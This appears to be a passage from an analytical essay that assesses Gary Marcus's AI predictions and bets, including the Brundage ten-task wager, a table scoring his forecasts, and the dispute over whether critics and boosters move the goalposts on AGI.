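Marcus also agreed in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, but he objected to Alexander's description of the wager as a bet that AI would "master image compositionality", the ability to build wholes correctly from their parts. Five prompts cannot show mastery, especially when they had been public for three years and a company could have trained on them. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. It failed four times in a row. In one picture the person had two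 arms and the bear had two heads.

The terms were also lenient. A model with only a 20% chance of drawing a prompt correctly would produce at least one correct picture in ten attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89). So the wager tested whether a model could follow the instructions at all, while Marcus cares about whether it does so reliably. GPT-4o exceeded the terms by getting all five prompts right on the first try. It also correctly drew a scene that was not in the bet, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, so memorising the five prompts can't be the whole explanation. But Alexander himself found a longer prompt that it could not get right.

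Vitor lost the argument as well as the bet, because he had accepted Alexander's prompts as a fair test of his view. Marcus had not accepted them, and had written in June 2022 that the real question was about the general problem rather than particular strings of words, so he did not move the goalposts when he rejected the result in 2025. He also made a new forecast that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He had found six in less than an hour, which gives a rough idea of what he meant by "easy".

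### Five tasks, then ten

Marcus has also set tests that he would accept as evidence of general intelligence. In 2022 Elon Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. He defined AGI as intelligence that is flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's. He listed five things he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029: follow a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and convert mathematical proofs into a form that a program can check. Musk would win if AI could do three of them.

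The technology entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa joined Marcus in offering the bet, and *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) announced the larger stake. Musk did not take the bet. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system would have to do all three tasks. That requirement is a fair reading of "general", but it made the challenge harder two years after he had set it.

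On 30 December 2024 Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet Gary Marcus that AI would be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Under the terms they published in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses if Brundage wins, and Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses if Marcus wins. At those odds Brundage needed to be about 91% sure of winning (20,000 / 22,000) for the bet to be worth taking. In January 2025 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

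A panel of judges will decide. The system may be partly tailored to each task, using around $1 million in computation and ten weeks of one person's work. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking.

| Task | On the 2022 list? | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Yes | Open |
| Answer questions about a new novel reliably | Yes | Open |
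| Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without hallucinations | No | Open |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | No | Strong progress on simple games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | No | Open |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code reliably | Yes | Strong progress, but "bug-free" is a very high standard |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | No | No known success |
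| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No | No known success |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | No | Arguable |
| Formalise proofs from the mathematical literature | Yes | Probably within reach |
| Cook in an unfamiliar kitchen | Yes | No known success; not part of the bet |

The new list is harder than the old one. Three tasks require work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, and a system that does the other seven still needs one of these to reach eight. Most people could not do any of these three, although they are generally intelligent. However, Brundage agreed to these terms, and both men wrote only that doing eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality, which does not imply that a system that fails lacks it.

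On 2 September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of these tasks. The next day, he wrote in his post on GPT-6 Astra that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. The same post reproduced ARC Prize's report of Astra's success at unfamiliar games. Those games fall far short of "almost any" video game, but they are close enough to the fourth task that Marcus should have mentioned the connection.

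The mathematical results came after he wrote this. Mowshowitz quotes Levent Alpöge as saying that he and Claude formalised their proof of the Riemann hypothesis "without assumptions". The agreed test is a much smaller job. The system has to correctly formalise all 20 papers in a set drawn from different areas, and the papers rely only on theorems already in formal libraries. Formalising one's own proof may be easier than formalising a stranger's, and fewer than half of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean certificate. But a system that could help with the Riemann proof could very likely be made to pass this test within the budget.

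Code is harder to judge. Programmers have used coding agents every day since late 2025, but an agent can be dependable enough for daily use and still write bugs. A programmer who averages one mistake per 10,000 lines has only a 37% chance of writing 10,000 lines without any. The Riemann code comes closest to being bug-free, because the checkers would have rejected a faulty step. But it doesn't fit the task well, because an expert guided the work and the goal was a formal statement rather than a description in ordinary language.

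Alpöge contributed too much to the Riemann proof for it to count as a discovery under the bet, although he says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a better candidate, since Anthropic reported that Claude found the core algorithm with no human input. There is no Nobel Prize for computer science, so the judges would have to decide whether the refutation counts.

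The tasks involving films, novels and legal briefs mainly need a careful test. Marcus has been asking for the film test since 2014, and he told Hoffmann that the films must be new and the model as reliable as an average viewer. The many invented citations in court filings mostly come from people using free or cheap tools, so they are weak evidence about the best system that $1 million can buy. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of the 2022 tasks before 2030. That seems reasonable, and if it happens, Marcus would lose the challenge, though Musk never accepted it.

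### Scoring the forecasts

In March 2024 Marcus reviewed about 20 claims from his Nautilus essay. He judged none of them wrong, marking most "still true" and the rest pending, open or too early to judge. He concluded that the essay was "right on the money", though he would slightly soften the title.

This overstates his success. Many of the claims, such as that AI often made stupid errors, described the systems of 2022 and so were not predictions. He also left out the essay's main forecast about the near future, his suggestion that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns. In the same review, he wrongly said that driverless cars had had no commercial rollout.

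His more specific forecasts give a fairer record. Unlike Rodney Brooks, he has not kept a fixed list with dates, so some of these forecasts come from open letters and social media posts.

| When | What Marcus said | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Deep learning is hitting a wall | Miss, if read as a forecast of a slowdown |
| Mid-2022 | Tesla will not ship cars that drive themselves everywhere in 2022 or 2023 | Hit |
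| June 2022 | GPT-4 will still be unreliable and often fail at reasoning | Hit |
| April 2024 | No AI will be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Hit |
| September 2024 | OpenAI misleads the public by talking about solving the Riemann hypothesis | Miss, though he gave no date |
| 2024 | Methods that rely on checking answers will help mathematics more than other fields | Hit so far |
| February 2025 | A major market correction will come, "possibly soon" | Too vague to score |
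| July 2025 | Failures to compose images correctly will be easy to find at the end of 2027 | Pending |
| September 2026 | Doubts that AI will be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027 | Pending |

Marcus made the April 2024 forecast in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, another open letter to Musk. The forecast covered GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and fell well short of general intelligence. Marcus was clearly right, but the forecast was easier than the $10 million suggests, because Musk's predictions are often extreme. Alexander had likewise agreed in advance that GPT-4 would make plenty of mistakes.

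The Riemann comment was a worse error, but a very common one. Häggström (2026) recalls the comment in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* but adds that the proof surprised most people. About a month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Marcus was better at predicting that AI would not reach a very high standard by an early date than at judging how far it could go.

A much larger count favours him. In March 2026, davegoldblatt had Claude and ChatGPT score 2,218 testable claims from Marcus's newsletter and found that more were right than wrong among those that could be checked, especially the specific technical ones. But the count weighs a minor remark about one chatbot the same as a forecast about the whole field, and it predates the autumn's mathematics.

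Alexander made dated forecasts of his own in June 2022. He gave a 97% chance that before 2030 Marcus would admit a language model based on deep learning was significantly better than those of 2022. Marcus had effectively done so by March 2024, when he wrote of "obvious and immense progress". Alexander gave only a 40% chance that AGI would arrive without another paradigm shift, so he was less committed to scaling alone than his title suggested.

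### Patched examples and changed definitions

The critics' main defence is that fixing an example does not fix the problem behind it. A developer can correct one wrong answer, or train on a thousand variations of it, and the model may still fail on the next question of the same kind. Marcus and Davis therefore need new examples. Marcus wrote in 2022 that their overall goalposts had stayed the same since *Rebooting AI*, their 2019 book, published before they had heard of GPT-2. The categories of question have been stable, including physical reasoning, social reasoning, and keeping track of objects and people. Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, compares their work to scientists building more sensitive instruments as they learn more about a phenomenon.

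This is a good defence of asking new questions, but it is less convincing if the new questions have to be much harder. Marcus himself wrote that it might take three paragraphs to make GPT-4 fail where one had been enough for GPT-3. If critics need longer and stranger prompts each year to produce the same kind of error, the error matters less to people who use the models, unless their own work is equally unusual.

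Some complaints about Marcus are that he fails to update when models improve, which is the opposite of moving the goalposts. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a LessWrong post from February 2025, accuses him of citing failures that the newest models had already overcome.

The critics also say their opponents have changed the meaning of general intelligence. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. By that definition, Greg Brockman was wrong, or at least far too early, to call GPT-6 Astra AGI, because nobody has shown that it can do this. Marcus, in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, complains that some people now use weaker definitions, while others write whole essays about AGI without defining it. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* describes companies dropping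 the term, some by claiming loftier goals.

An essay in *Nature* argued that AGI had already arrived. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, replied that this claim confused high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2022 that he was happy with Marcus's definition of AGI. He later implied that sceptics keep moving the goalposts. Marcus responded in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* with a list of old tests that models still failed, including the film test from 2014.

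Deadlines have moved as well. Musk's date for AGI was 2029 when Marcus first challenged him. In April 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than any person by around the end of 2025, and in August 2026 he expected it to be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus fairly objects that Musk did not acknowledge missing the 2025 date, though a forecaster may change a date when the evidence changes.

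The strict charge against Marcus mostly fails. He kept the film test for twelve years and never treated the image wager or ARC as decisive. He made his tests harder, by requiring a single system in 2024 and then adding prize-winning work, but he did so before any machine had passed them.

The tests themselves have hardly changed, but his account of what they are testing has changed more. The 2022 title was about deep learning. By early 2025 he was writing about "pure scaling", and his Twitter profile said that he had "warned everyone in 2022 that scaling would run out". In June 2022 he also exempted language models combined with symbolic systems from his criticism. His example was Jurassic-X, which its developers had deliberately built as a hybrid. He now also counts a language model that writes and runs Python as a hybrid. He can therefore attribute such a model's successes to the symbols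 and its failures to the network, which makes the insufficiency claim very hard to refute.

The bet with Brundage avoids this problem because its terms allow any kind of AI system. Marcus has agreed in writing that success at eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. If the judges find that AI has succeeded at eight and he then asks for something else, he will have moved the goalposts in the strict sense.
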